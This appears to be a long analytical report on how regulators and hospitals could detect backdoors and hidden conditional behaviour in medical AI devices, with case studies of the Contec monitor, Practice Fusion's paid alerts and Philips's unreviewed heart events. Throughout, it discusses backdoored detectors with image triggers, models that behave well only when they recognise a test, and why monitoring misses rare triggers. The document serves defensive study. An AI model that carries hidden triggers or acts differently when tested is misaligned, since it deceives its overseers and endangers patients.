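### Drift in inputs and outputs

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or performance after it enters use. To look for it, an analyst records the detector's scores during a normal month and calculates what share of scans falls into each of several score bands. The analyst repeats this every month and compares the shares. A common measure of the difference is the population stability index:

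index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, an index above 0.1 calls for a closer look.

Suppose a hospital buys an X-ray machine whose images the detector handles badly, exposing a dormant fault. Before the purchase, 80% of scans score low, 15% score in the middle and 5% score high enough for an alert. Afterwards the shares are 85%, 13% and 2%. The population stability index for this shift is only 0.03, although the hospital has lost more than half of its alerts. Counting alerts works better, because a drop from 60 a month to 24 is far too large to be chance. An analyst who also tracks which machine took each image would notice the new machine on its first day of use.

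The corner mark would change the index by about one ten-billionth. It would remove roughly 18 alerts a year from a total of 365,000, which varies by more than 1,000 either way by chance. An attacker who adds the mark to a few chosen scans would be just as hard to detect. Once the line of code that stops all alerts after a certain date took effect, any hospital that counts its alerts would notice within days.

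A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would behave badly from its first day in use, so its first month would be a misleading baseline. The analyst would have to compare its scores in use with its premarket test scores instead.

### Comparison with later diagnoses

A more direct check is to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's report and match it with the detector's log. This gives a list of every collapse that a radiologist reported and the detector missed. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry pools such comparisons from many sites.

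The mark barely changes the detector's average sensitivity, but an analyst can sort the list by features of the image. If the mark had no effect, the detector would miss a marked collapse one time in ten, so the chance of missing k marked collapses in a row would be 0.1^k. An analyst who checks m features can expect about m × 0.1^k of them to look this bad by accident. To keep that number below 0.05, the analyst needs:

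k ≥ log10(20 × m)

For 10,000 features, the formula gives 5.3, so six marked collapses are enough if the detector missed all of them. Collecting six would take about ten months with logs from all 500 hospitals, eight years with logs from 50, and 400 years with logs from one.

The search also works only if one of the 10,000 features corresponds to the mark, so a registry that collects scores and diagnoses without the images could show that the detector does worse at one hospital, but not why. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy laws in the United States and Europe may restrict the pooling of patient data that the search requires. The diagnoses themselves may also be wrong. If a radiologist overlooks a collapse because the detector raised no alert, the log will record the detector's miss as a correct result.

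Comparing a device's outputs with patients' diagnoses can in principle expose hidden behavior of any origin, and it works especially well for a model that detects when it is being tested. Suppose a device catches 90% of collapses in testing but only 84% in use. One hospital would need about a year of cases to see the gap, while 500 hospitals pooling their cases would need about a day. The gap would justify an investigation but would not prove hidden behavior, because the patients in use may be harder to diagnose.

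### Reference tests and sample reviews

A hospital or maker can also keep a set of scans with known diagnoses and run them through the live system every night. If an image model has frozen weights, a clearly different score on the same scan means somebody has changed the software or its settings. The test would expose an unannounced update that changed the model's answers to those scans, and it would expose the date condition on the first night after the date. Running the test on a spare copy with the clock set a year ahead could expose the condition before any patient was affected.

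Running the same scans every night doesn't improve the chance of testing the device on the corner mark. A random set of 1,000 scans has a 5% chance of including the mark, and that chance is still 5% after a year of reruns. A dishonest maker that knows the test set could also program the device to recognize those scans.

In a sample review, clinicians judge the device's output on randomly chosen real cases. If they reviewed 1% of the detector's scans, or 200 a day, they would see a marked scan about every 100 days but a marked collapse only once in 14 years. Sample reviews are much better at finding common problems that laboratory tests miss. If a chatbot gives poor advice in 5% of real conversations but never in a benchmark, a sample of 60 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer, though the reviewer still has to recognize it.

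### Disagreement between independent models

A hospital could run a second detector from another company on the same scans. If it also catches 90% of collapsed lungs and doesn't share the backdoor, it would flag six or seven of the year's seven marked collapses, all of which the first detector would miss.

If the two detectors made their ordinary errors independently, the second would also catch about 13,100 of the first one's 14,600 ordinary misses. The marked scans would then be about 1 in 2,000 of the disagreements, no more concentrated than in the full list of misses. In practice, the two detectors are likely to miss many of the same faint or partly hidden collapses. If the second caught only 30% of the first one's ordinary misses, the list of disagreements would shrink to about 4,400 scans. The marked collapses would stay on the list because they are not especially difficult for a clean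 model to detect. They would make up about 1 in 660 of the scans on it, and many would stand out further because one detector gave a very high score and the other a very low one.

These figures include only collapses that a radiologist has confirmed. Without those diagnoses, someone would also have to check about 600 false alarms a day from the second detector, slightly more than one per hospital.

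Abtahi and colleagues suggest adding the two previous versions of the same product to the comparison. That should cost less than buying a competitor's product, but it can expose only a backdoor introduced in a recent update.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. The paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

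A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorized a generative AI device. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc as a language model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may differ because UpDoc's product uses a fixed protocol behind its conversation with the patient.

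The paper would rate risk on two scales. One runs from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other is the harm that a wrong output could cause. In the FDA's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department rates high. A collapsed-lung detector with a hidden trigger would get the same rating as one without a trigger, because the ratings are based on what a device is supposed to do.

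Before sale, a generative device would go through a "competency-based" evaluation, which the FDA compares to the assessment of doctors. It would begin with benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests outside patient care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the tests would apply to the final product as hospitals would use it, not to the foundation model alone. The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance.

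Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks might cover, two of which could reveal some conditional behavior. One is whether adversarial prompts or long conversations can push the device outside its intended role. The other involves repeating and rephrasing questions and changing the order of the information. Rephrasing could expose a dormant fault tied to a particular wording, but a planted code word would go undetected unless a tester happened to type it. The FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data.

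The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general competency and asks for tests of the specific tasks a device performs. Such tests would give clearer results for those tasks, but they would make it easier to overlook what the device does when a user asks about something else.

The next step is clinical confirmation, which could range from running the device on past patients' records to a prospective study. One option between these is shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but its output doesn't affect care. This is probably the best premarket check on a model that recognizes tests, because the inputs are the same as in ordinary use. But it would be unlikely to expose behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Three months of shadow deployment at four hospitals would cover about 14,400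 of the detector's scans, with about a 50% chance of including a marked scan but only a 1.4% chance of including a marked collapse.

### Automated supervisors and changing foundation models

One question in the paper is whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring after sale. The main weakness of clinicians' reviews is that they cover only a small sample of conversations, and an agent could read them all. Hall Render notes that the FDA expects these agents would need evaluation too.

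Innolitics has proposed checking an AI grader by having engineers and radiologists audit its judgments, with an acceptance rate above 95%, and by using a second model. Such an audit would show whether the grader is usually right, but would not reveal one that fails only when a trigger is present. A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the device might also share its backdoor. For benchmarking, the FDA wants expert graders, including language models used as graders, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Applying the same rule to supervisory agents would reduce the risk of a shared backdoor.

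A device may also change because its foundation model changes. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could replace it without telling the device maker. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives contracts and technical controls as examples. A contract can require the supplier to give advance notice and keep the device on a fixed version of the model. But the maker can't hash a file it doesn't have, so it would have to trust the supplier or infer a change from the model's answers.

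In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. A nightly test would catch an update that made the model noticeably worse. But generative models can answer the same question differently each time. On 1,000 questions with a 90% success rate, chance alone could move the result by as much as 1.9 percentage points either way. Even if every answer stayed the same, the new model could still behave differently on up to 1 question in 333 by the rule of three, so a version with a rare backdoor could easily pass.

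The FDA has also not decided how to handle such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Prior authorization would be hard to enforce for an update that the maker learns about afterwards.

To address device makers' limited knowledge of foundation models, the paper proposes a voluntary "master file". A model developer would send the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, benchmark results, commitments about updates and whether audit logs are available. The file would not authorize the model for medical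 use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product.

The FDA couldn't search a model for backdoors using the items on this list, which include neither the weights nor the training data. Even a detailed account of where the data came from has limits. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says the datasets are often so large that developers can't know everything in them.

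The master file could still help with monitoring, because it would show the FDA which devices share a foundation model. If someone found a backdoor in one of them, the agency would know where else to look. It would also know whether two products are independent enough to check each other. A hospital choosing a second detector would need the same information, but the file is confidential. Developers may not submit one anyway, because they have what the FDA acknowledges is "limited incentive to disclose".

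### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for stronger monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, had proposed such a trade at an FDA advisory meeting in 2024. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring continues after launch and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save companies money before the product earns revenue.

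The numbers support this argument for rare triggers. The detector processes 20,000 scans on its first day in use, 20 times as many as in a 1,000-scan premarket test. Cutting that test to 300 scans would reduce its chance of including a scan with the corner mark from 5% to 1.5%, so the FDA would lose very little protection.

Common faults are easier to find before a wide release. Suppose the detector catches 80% of collapsed lungs, not the 90% its maker expects. A premarket test on 300 collapsed lungs would almost certainly reveal the shortfall without putting a patient at risk. If the maker skipped the test and released the detector to all 500 hospitals, the detector would miss 40 more collapses a day than expected, or 1,200 over a month of monitoring before anyone acted. Starting with ten hospitals would reduce that to 24 and still provide enough cases in a month to expose the problem.

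Monitoring also detects a trigger only after it has affected patients. Even with complete logs from every hospital, an analyst looking for the corner mark needs six missed collapses to find it. If the trigger never occurs by accident, monitoring cannot detect it until an attacker uses it, and that first use may cause serious harm. Neither a premarket accuracy test nor monitoring protects the patients harmed before detection. Searching the model and its training data might protect them, but the trade would not encourage such a search.

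The FDA has considered similar trades before. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) announced guidance on when the agency might accept more uncertainty before approval and balance it with controls afterwards. Its examples were breakthrough devices and devices for small groups of patients, both under premarket approval, the route that only about 1% of AI devices take. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the device center has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. If so, the FDA should get that authority before it relaxes the premarket requirements. Otherwise, it would give up evidence in exchange for monitoring it might be unable to enforce.

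A pilot program called TEMPO already goes further for some digital health products. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. How much the program can reveal about conditional behavior will depend on how many patients take part, whether companies keep the conversations, and whether independent clinicians review them.

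Formal policy could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but the key guidance documents only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, including the first change plans in 2020.

### Who does the monitoring

Hospitals differ in how closely they monitor their AI. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers like hers examine AI tools extensively, but monitoring standards are generally looser than they should be. The American Hospital Association has warned that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. Small hospitals also have fewer cases, so even a well-staffed one would struggle to find a rare fault in its own data.

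The association made this point in response to an earlier FDA request. On September 30, 2025, the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The topics included data sources, performance metrics and what should lead to a reassessment. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA was especially interested in methods already used at scale.

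MedTech Dive found predictable differences among the more than 100 responses. Hospitals and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device companies, argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. Patients asked for more openness, including notice when a model changes.

Locked models, which don't change on their own, can still have hidden conditional behavior. The backdoored detector is a locked model that behaves differently when a scan has the mark. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry less risk and not need monitoring after sale. This is reasonable if the only concern is a model that alters itself, but it fails for hidden conditional behavior.

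The 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Responsibility was again in dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance because the groups consider those companies best equipped to evaluate their own products.

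The provider groups have a strong case when it comes to backdoors planted by outsiders. The maker has the model, the training data and customers at all 500 hospitals, so only it could easily assemble the logs needed to find the corner mark. But the same arrangement would protect a maker that had built in a hidden function, because it would control the evidence against itself. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their devices.

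Each hospital could guard against this by keeping the detector's score and software version for every scan, about 40 short entries a day, alongside the scans and radiologists' reports it already archives. An independent registry or an FDA investigator, rather than the hospital, could then use these records to reconstruct what the detector did without asking its maker.

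## Case reports: hidden and dormant functions found in clinical products

Investigators have worked out what happened in three clinical products that, under certain conditions, did things their users didn't know about: a patient monitor with a disputed backdoor, a health record system with alerts that drug companies paid for, and a heart-monitoring service that failed to pass on some abnormal rhythms. The monitor's function was in ordinary program code, the alerts followed set criteria, and the heart-monitoring failure came from a wrong setting. None of the three was a backdoor in an AI model. People can read code, criteria and settings, yet premarket review didn't expose any of these functions.

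### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, blood oxygen, temperature and breathing. Contec Medical Systems makes it in China, and resellers offer it under other names, such as the Epsimed MN-120.

The case began when an anonymous researcher reported to the US cybersecurity agency CISA that specially formatted network messages could make the monitor run an attacker's code. CISA then examined three versions of the monitor's firmware, its built-in software. One came from the researcher, and the other two were corrected versions that Contec sent on November 9 and December 17, 2024. The researcher had also supplied a record of unusual network traffic. While looking into that traffic, CISA's team found a function in all three versions that works like this:

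1. The monitor turns on its network connection, even if the connection was off.
2. It connects to a shared folder at a fixed internet address, ignoring the hospital's network settings.
3. If the folder contains a file with the expected name, the monitor copies everything in the folder over its own programs.
4. It disconnects without recording which files have changed.

Anyone who controls a computer at that address could therefore replace the monitor's software and make it display false readings. Public records show that the address belongs to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the address but did not observe any communication with the university.

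The team also set up a simulated network, attached sensors and created a fake patient. When the monitor started, it connected to the simulated address and immediately began sending the patient's data. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, an advisory that the agency revised in February 2025, gives a different condition for each function:

| Condition | What the monitor does | Who reported it |
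|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to update the monitor from its menu | Overwrites its programs with files from the fixed address | The anonymous researcher |
| Someone presses a certain key at the right moment during start-up | Much the same, through a separate program | The security company Claroty |
| A patient is connected, with the default settings | Sends unencrypted patient data to the fixed address | The anonymous researcher |

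Ordinary product tests could easily miss the two update functions. Someone checking the monitor's temperature and blood pressure readings has no reason to start an update. Even if they did, they would probably see it fail, because the copying begins only if the right file is waiting at the other end. A recording of the monitor's network traffic would show the attempt, though, even if the tester didn't know what the function was for. Similarly, a hospital that logged outgoing connections might have noticed the patient data being sent.

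Contec's December version partially fixed the weakness that the researcher had first reported by removing a line that turned on the network at start-up. This had no effect on the hidden function, which can turn on the network without that line. The company was fixing something else, so it may not have meant to keep the function. But a hospital that installed this version and saw the network stay off at start-up could have wrongly concluded that the monitor was safe. CISA avoided this mistake only because its team had read the program.

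### Backdoor or insecure design

CISA considered whether the function was an unusual way to install updates and judged this very unlikely. Manufacturers typically deliver updates in packages that let them track which version each device has. Contec's function doesn't track versions or check that the files are genuine, and it overwrites files without keeping a record, so a hospital can't know what software its monitors are running. CISA also found it odd that the monitor uses a numeric address instead of a registered name. A registered name would formally tie the function to whoever registered it, so using only a number gives the people behind a backdoor some deniability.

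Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reaches the opposite conclusion. The company's researchers bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and read the firmware. They found the same kind of copying routine, but also found the address in Contec's manuals. The manuals tell hospitals to assign that address to their own central monitoring computer, which collects readings from the bedside monitors. Resellers' manuals give the same address.

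If a hospital follows these instructions, the monitors should connect to the hospital's own computer at the address. According to Claroty, Contec's mistake was to choose an address on the public internet instead of one reserved for private networks. In a hospital with a different setup, the monitors would try to reach the address over the internet and could send patient data there. When Claroty checked, nobody was running a suitable file server at the address.

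Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor during start-up, so it believed an attacker would have to be near the device. On February 25, 2025, CISA added this function to its advisory as "hidden functionality". CISA kept the word "backdoor" for the menu function, although the two do nearly the same thing.

Claroty's explanation seems more likely. An address printed in a manual is a poor choice for someone who wants deniability, and a careless company could easily leave out signatures and logs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a deliberate backdoor could look exactly like a badly made update routine. A hospital can also learn from the printed address where its data should go, but not that the monitor will accept any program it finds there.

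Part of the disagreement is over the word "backdoor". The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines a backdoor as "hidden functionality that device users are not told about" and that can let unauthorized people bypass security controls. This definition doesn't mention intent. If a backdoor has to be deliberate, nobody has proved that the monitor contains one.

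The danger to a patient is the same whether the function was a design mistake or planted. At Claroty's 2022 conference, the company's researchers impersonated the address and installed their own program on a monitor. They then faked a patient's vital signs and made the monitor unusable, as a ransomware attacker might. But intent affects what a regulator should do next. After a design mistake, it should look for similar mistakes in the company's other products, while a planted function would be a reason to distrust everything the company has submitted.

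### The warnings, the patch and the recall

CISA and the FDA issued their warnings on January 30, 2025, at least two years after Claroty's demonstration. No software fix existed then. The FDA advised hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. Hospitals that couldn't turn off the wireless connection were told to stop using the monitor. The agency had authorized only wired connections, but it knew that some of the monitors might have wireless ones. It knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents related to the weaknesses.

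On July 2, 2025, the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes networking altogether. Staff can no longer follow a patient from another room, which may be why a hospital bought a networked monitor. Hospitals have to request the patch from Contec, and installing it takes specialized expertise. Because it removes all networking, the patch is easy to check. A technician can connect the monitor to a test network, try each of the known triggers and see whether the monitor sends anything.

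The FDA put Contec's recall in Class II, like the recalls of pacemakers and insulin pumps with insecure radio links. RegDataLab's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd*, a compilation of FDA records, dates the recall to April 10, 2025, while a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026) gives May 14. Contec may have started the recall on the first date, and the FDA may have classified it on the second.

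It is unclear how long the function existed. CISA lists all versions of the monitor as affected, and Claroty demonstrated the weakness in 2022, so the function was in use for at least two and a half years before the July patch. Contec's programmers presumably knew about the copying routine, and the address was in the manual. But only someone who examined the firmware or the network traffic was likely to realize what the two could do together.

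State law provided another way to investigate. In June 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed Contec and Epsimed for information (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). The office alleges that Contec concealed serious security problems and that both companies may have misled buyers about the monitors' quality. It could seek damages and penalties under Florida's consumer protection law. The office also alleges that Contec falsely described the monitors as FDA-approved. The FDA had authorized them for wired use, but in device law "approved" usually refers to premarket approval.

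The monitor was on sale before section 524B, the cybersecurity law for devices, took effect on March 29, 2023. In May 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices that the FDA had cleared before that date. The following month he introduced the *Countering Chinese Cyberthreats for Patients Act* (2026), which his office says would require a review of older networked devices from China and direct the FDA to recall dangerous ones.

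A review of older devices would fill a gap in the law. Limiting it to one country is harder to justify if the monitor's problem was bad design, since American companies have also sold devices with serious security weaknesses. Supporters could reply that a foreign government might pressure a manufacturer to exploit such a weakness, even an accidental one.

### What the FDA's inspector found

An FDA investigator visited Contec in Qinhuangdao from June 9 to 12, 2025. The resulting warning letter of October 2, the FDA's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), cited violations of the rules on quality and on reporting corrections but did not mention a backdoor.

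One violation concerned a corrective action file that called for a new cybersecurity management plan. Contec closed the file on March 18, but the plan did not take effect until June 5, four days before the inspection began. The FDA also found that Contec had not properly implemented its risk management procedure for the monitor's software, or checked whether customers understood what the recall required of them.

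Another violation makes the lack of reported injuries less reassuring. Contec had not logged several complaints made through online stores, or one from Canada's device regulator, and had not assessed whether it should report them to the FDA. A customer's complaint to an online store about strange readings on a monitor might therefore never have reached the agency. The FDA's statement that it knew of no injuries may well be correct, but it depended partly on a company that kept poor records.

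The FDA also found that Contec's recall letter to customers contained a paragraph missing from the copy Contec sent to the agency. The FDA relies on such copies to judge whether customers are getting the right instructions. The warning letter does not describe the missing paragraph, so it is unclear whether the omission was important.

The inspection also covered some of Contec's newer products. According to RegDataLab, the FDA cleared two of the company's ultrasound systems in May 2024, more than a year after section 524B took effect. For one, the security test report left out several tests that the company's plan required, including tests of how well the system separates parts of a network. For the other, testers had found two security risks, and Contec had not recorded the resulting patch as a departure from the plan. A reviewer could have spotted the missing tests by comparing the plan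 with the report, if the submission contained both.

The FDA began taking steps to stop all of Contec's devices at the US border until the company corrects the violations. The agency could impose this strong penalty without proving intent or analyzing any code. But the inspection took place more than four months after the public warning. If an inspector had come in 2023, they would probably have noticed the poor complaint handling and incomplete test records, while the copying function would have been just a few lines in a large program.

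### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

The Contec monitor's function was invisible to its users. Practice Fusion, a health record company, showed doctors its alerts but concealed why they appeared. When a patient's data met set criteria, the software displayed treatment advice. In at least one case, a drug company had paid for the advice.

On January 27, 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). The company admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which prosecutors called "Pharma Co. X". According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the manufacturer paid nearly $1 million for a pain alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release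 opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert.

The government alleged that Practice Fusion had similar arrangements for 13 other alerts. Drug companies allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes wrote the text. Some alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the civil claims remain allegations.

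The settlement had two parts:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine and forfeited proceeds | More than $26 million |
| Civil settlements with the federal government and states | About $118.6 million |

Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts. The Verge Today's *Opioids software practice fusion justice painkillers charges medical records* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 230 million from 2016 to 2019, but doesn't make clear whether all of these were pain alerts. Allscripts, the health technology company that bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the settlement involved conduct before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. But the announcement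 covers a period that runs to 2019, so some of the alerts apparently continued under the new owner.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the effect on prescriptions. Suppose that doctors would normally prescribe an opioid at 10% of the visits that meet an alert's criteria, and that the alert raises this to 11%. A common approximation gives the number of visits needed, both with and without the alert, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

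visits per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average prescription rate and d is the difference between the groups. With p = 0.105 and d = 0.01, the comparison needs about 15,000 visits per group. A company with millions of patient records could easily run it, but a doctor with a few hundred relevant visits a year could not. Every extra prescription would also have come from a doctor who had seen the alert and agreed with it.

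Even this comparison would show only that the alert changed prescriptions, as alerts are supposed to do. The kickbacks made it illegal, and the evidence for them was in the company's records and its dealings with the manufacturer. Federal prosecutors investigated with the FBI and the health department's inspector general. The Justice Department did not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. The settlement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to a public archive of more than 400 documents.

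The government also alleged that Practice Fusion cheated in a separate federal program that certified its record software. To get certified, the software had to let users export standardized summaries for all their patients. Practice Fusion allegedly told the certifying body that its software could do this when several versions could not. After certification, the company allegedly removed users' access to the feature. A certifier that relies on a company's statements and doesn't check again would have missed both problems. The FDA has a similar weakness when it relies on device makers to follow their change plans.

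### Would the FDA oversee such an alert today?

Under the FDA's current guidance, as Faruq and Deoras describe it, the pain alert would probably meet three of the four conditions for falling outside device law. It appeared in a record system and, as far as is known, did not analyze images or signals from monitoring equipment. It combined patient information with medical guidelines, and its advice was for health care professionals.

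The remaining condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. If the alert cited its guideline and showed which patient data had set it off, a doctor could check both, but couldn't see that a marketing department had helped choose the guideline. The payment was arguably part of the basis, so hiding it should bring the alert under device law. The FDA might equally decide that a doctor with the guideline and the patient's data has enough to judge independently, particularly since chronic pain rarely requires a decision within minutes.

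If the alert met all four conditions, the FDA would not review it before sale, and the device rules on adverse event reports and recalls would not apply. If it failed any of them, the FDA could treat it as a device. But the company makes the first assessment, and a company secretly taking kickbacks is unlikely to ask the agency to check its conclusion. FDA review might not help much anyway, because a reviewer could confirm that the alert followed its stated guideline without learning why the company chose that guideline.

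Prosecutors found a more suitable remedy in their settlement, which requires an independent organization to review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. This is a kind of premarket review triggered by outside funding, but it applies to only one company. Regulators could ask every maker of decision support software to disclose outside payments connected with the software's recommendations, and prosecutors could use a false disclosure as evidence.

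### Philips and the heart events that nobody reviewed

Nothing suggests that anyone intended the failure at Philips. The company's Monitoring Service Application processes heart recordings from devices that patients wear outside the hospital. It identifies possible abnormal rhythms and sends them to a cardiology technician, who reviews them before they are reported to the patient's doctor.

From July 2022 to July 2024, some of these events never reached a technician. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists several types that an algorithm had identified and that should have gone to a doctor, including ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and blocks in the heart's electrical signals. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem and put the recall in the most serious class. As with the reports about the TruDi surgical system,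 these figures don't establish what caused each injury.

The immediate cause was that a step called "Secondary Analysis" was disabled, so the software did not send some events on for review, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The record covers versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the wrong setting apparently remained through several updates. It lists 41,282 customers but only one copy of the software, which would explain how a single setting could affect patients across the country.

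The FDA lists the cause as "Use error", while Philips calls it a software configuration issue. Both descriptions could be right if an employee chose the wrong setting. But a researcher who searched the recall database only for software design faults would miss this recall, which is one of the most harmful software failures in the database.

According to the FDA's recall notice, Philips and its subsidiary Braemar identified the problem. In a public statement, Philips (2025) said it was "acting fast on post market surveillance signals". The company does not specify the signals, which could have been complaints, injury reports or its own checks. It may have acted quickly once it had them, but by then the failure had lasted about two years.

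Philips did not send customers an explanation until several months later, on December 18, 2024, and the FDA announced the problem on January 13, 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025). MedTech Dive, citing the FDA's database, reported that the recall began on November 20, but the database now lists December 18.

The failure was hard to notice because doctors were still getting other reports. A doctor who heard nothing urgent about a patient would naturally conclude that nothing urgent had happened. Testing the algorithm would not have revealed the failure, because it had detected the unreported events.

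Counting notifications would be a slow way to find such a fault. Suppose the service normally sends doctors 100 urgent notifications a day and the wrong setting blocks three of them. The daily number could vary by about 20 either way by chance, so a drop to 97 would not stand out. Over a year, the service would send about 1,100 fewer notifications than expected. That is too many to be chance, but the company might attribute the shortfall to having fewer or healthier patients.

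A much better check compares the number of events entering the system with the number that technicians have reviewed or the software has deliberately filtered out. In this example, the two totals would differ by at least three on the first day. A nightly reference test could also confirm that stored recordings of dangerous rhythms reach a technician's screen. Neither check requires anyone to know which setting might be wrong.

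The recordings still existed, so Philips could offer to reprocess them. Doctors chose which patients to include, and Philips did not contact patients itself. Newly discovered urgent events would appear in a summary report instead of triggering the usual urgent notifications. A patient who wore a monitor in the summer of 2022 might learn of a dangerous rhythm more than two years late, and only if the doctor had requested the new analysis.

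### From code and settings to weights

Only some of these lessons apply to the weights of an AI model. CISA could point to the instructions that copied files onto the monitor, and Claroty could check them independently, so the two disagreed mainly about why the function was there. Philips could trace its failure to a single setting. A backdoor in a detector's weights has no such instructions or setting, so experts could disagree about whether it exists. A maker that retrained the model also couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone by reading the new weights. The methods that apply best don't require understanding the software, such as comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, keeping the original recordings and asking who paid for a function. Even these would be less effective against a hidden trigger. Contec's monitor produced unusual network traffic and Philips's software left events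 unreviewed, but a backdoored detector would record a low score, as it does for thousands of healthy patients every day.
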